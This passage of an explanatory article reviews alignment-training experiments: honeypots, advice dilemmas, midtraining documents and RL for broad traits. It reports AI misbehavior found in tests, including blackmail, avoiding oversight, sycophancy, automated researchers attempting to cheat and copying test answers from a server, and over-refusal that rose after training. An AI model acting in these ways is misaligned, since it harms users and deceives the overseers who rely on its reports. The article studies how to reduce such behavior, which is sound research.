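More recent experiments have changed both the prompts and the responses the model is trained on. When training on honeypots failed to improve Claude's behavior in broader audits, Kutasov and colleagues tried conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

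In one example, a security architect for a power grid says attackers are moving faster than staff can approve countermeasures. Staff must approve any countermeasure that affects more than 10% of the network, a rule adopted after an automated one cut power to 47,000 customers. The architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to choose a number, asks whether anyone has fixed the cause of the earlier outage, and suggests allowing immediate automatic action only when it is low-impact and easy to reverse.

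Training on 3 million tokens of these advice conversations reduced misbehavior in the honeypots to about 1%, even though the conversations only involved talking to users and the honeypots required the model to act through tools. Reaching the same rate with honeypot-like data had taken 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in the audits.

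To make the data, Claude derived scenarios from Anthropic's constitution and drafted the user's message. It revised the message to sound more natural, for instance by removing introductions that a real user would leave out, and then wrote a response under hidden instructions to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then compared the response with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it.

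The researchers tested two of these steps by leaving them out. When they skipped the revision of the user's message, misbehavior was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite of the response, it was 19%, hardly better than the original model's 22%. The dilemmas and reasonable first-draft advice alone therefore reduced misbehavior very little.

The reason advice worked better than honeypots is less clear. The two datasets differ in their settings, but the honeypot responses also had no comparable rewriting step, and they might have carried over better with one. A fair test of whether a setting unlike the honeypots helped would apply the same rewriting to both datasets.

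### Documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also tried teaching a model about good behavior before training it to chat. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, and mixed in stories about AIs behaving well. They trained a base model on this material and then on generic chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 19% can't be compared with the 1% for advice because the starting models and tests were different.

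Adding about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wanted the stories to show a character's reasons as well as its actions, but they don't know whether that was necessary. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

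Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes midtraining (training between pretraining and post-training) a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, and another copy on documents about AIs making bad ones. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic chat and agentic tests, the two models had similar scores overall, although the first did better in a blackmail scenario.

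OpenAI used different documents and did no safety training afterward, so its results don't directly contradict Anthropic's. Documents may mainly help when later training also includes examples of the behavior they describe.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from an invented job, assigning crews to trading runs. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

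When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheaper crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter about as often when they asked about it, so a developer who only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

The other examples fit both motives, so only the 164 could show the model which one to follow, which makes their small number less surprising. The same thing could happen in a sycophancy fix if nearly all the examples fit several lessons and a few careless ones reward the wrong lesson. The result also suggests that a few well-chosen examples could rule out an unwanted lesson.

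Documents were also a weak substitute for examples of particular rules. When the later training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised one model's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%. Adherence rose less when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone apply them.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of varied training data more directly, in reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Most of their original training prompts contained a harmful request or jailbreak, with little or no system prompt. They made new versions that kept the user's messages but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for the request, mixing in these versions made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypots. The model may have learned that its safety training also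 applied when tools were present, but the varied system prompts could have caused some or all of the effect.

### Rewarding good judgment

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested a similar idea at OpenAI with better controls. They generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning, and a comparison model with the same amount of computing power on standard data only.

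The researchers then ran 53 tests that other people had developed or that OpenAI already used for other purposes. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Two further experiments help explain the result. In one, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. The resulting model did not significantly improve on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original had improved on seven. As with Anthropic's dilemmas, the prompts alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

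In the other, they used only conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, for example, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%. This is strong evidence that training on one subject can affect others, at least when it rewards broad traits like honesty.

Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT use. The model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The published averages imply a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model therefore improved in realistic conversations too, but by less. Even these tests don't use a representative sample of ordinary conversations, since OpenAI selected at least some of the prompts because they provoke deception.

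The training also raised refusals from 1.5% to 2.7% in a representative sample of everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how many of the added refusals were mistakes. When they compared only responses in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so the added refusals don't explain most of the improvement.

### Which explanation has the best evidence?

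Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action, but their experiments also fit other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence from Anthropic | Did an experiment isolate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses give reasons | Honeypot transcripts with more ethical discussion lowered misbehavior to 3%, compared with 15% for plain refusals | Partly: the decision stayed the same, but other qualities of the response could change |
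| Responses are better | Leaving out the rewriting of advice raised misbehavior from about 1% to 19% | Yes, but not which improvements mattered |
| Settings are more varied | Added tools and system prompts sped up improvement | Partly: the researchers added both together |
| Training differs from the test | Advice did better than honeypots in the audits | No: the responses also differed |

The strongest evidence is that training on better responses makes a fix more general. Giving reasons may be what makes a response better, but no experiment compared equally careful responses with and without reasons. Training on longer explanations could also just teach a model to discuss ethics at length.

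Training examples with simple responses can sometimes produce good results. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for ways to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After trying more than 50 solutions, Sonnet found one that used just over 2,000 examples built from simple templates or public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training, and the benchmarks may be easier to satisfy than real users.

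Distance from the test is the hardest explanation to assess, partly because it isn't obvious how to measure distance. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, then measured how each model's behavior changed on 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (correlation 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when applying those values was a better predictor (0.45). Developers therefore can't reliably judge how far a fix will spread by reading a description of it.

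### Choosing the mixture

Training directly on an attack is enough when the model fails only on that attack. For example, if a model refuses dangerous requests but answers them when they are written in a particular code, a developer can train it on many requests in that code and test it on new ones. If the model then fails on a second code, the fault is broader, and the developer should train on more varied disguises. Direct training also makes sense as a quick repair while people are exploiting a weakness, as long as nobody treats a good score on that attack as evidence that the model resists others.

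For a broader fault such as sycophancy, developers should write good responses to varied, realistic situations, including some in which the user never pushes back. The training data should also include failed attempts to provoke the model. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that including them only slightly reduces performance on adversarial tests and preserves more of the model's performance elsewhere.

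The mixture also needs harmless near-matches, meaning prompts that resemble the adversarial ones but call for the opposite response. *Selective Generalization* shows what can happen without them. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too, even about capital cities and medicine.

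If the user is always wrong in the training data for a sycophancy fix, the model could learn to reject corrections even when the user is right, so Ma and colleagues included valid user corrections in their mixture. The near-matches should also cover the same subjects as the adversarial prompts. When Azarbal and colleagues added examples of correcting users about capital cities, the model remained sycophantic about divisors. Only examples of correcting users about divisors fixed this.

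Ordinary conversations help keep the rest of the model's behavior stable, but simply adding a few may not be enough. In a separate experiment, about 300 examples of good behavior failed to stop training on bad medical advice from causing wider misbehavior. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of what the main training was meant to teach. A penalty for changing the model's behavior on them worked better:

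total loss = loss on the main training data + β × D

Here D measures how far the model's next-word probabilities on the chosen examples have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A developer could use the same method to limit a fix's effects on ordinary conversations. But the penalty would also preserve the original model's faults, so the developer should choose conversations that the original model handled well.

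None of these studies establishes the best proportions. OpenAI's 5% was enough to improve behavior broadly, but refusals still rose in everyday chats even though the other 95% of the training was standard. Developers have to try several mixtures and measure behavior in ordinary conversation after each one.

Some tests must therefore stay out of training, because a test loses much of its value once a model has trained on similar prompts. Anthropic gave its automated researchers one set of benchmarks and judged their best methods on others the researchers had never seen. It also had a model check about 1,600 transcripts of their work for cheating, and the model found attempts in 39. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by copying test answers from a remote server, so an automated researcher should have no access to the final test.

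A developer who compares 50 training mixtures on the same held-out test will tend to choose one whose score was raised by luck. That test can guide the search, but the final estimate should come from a second test that nobody has used to choose between mixtures.
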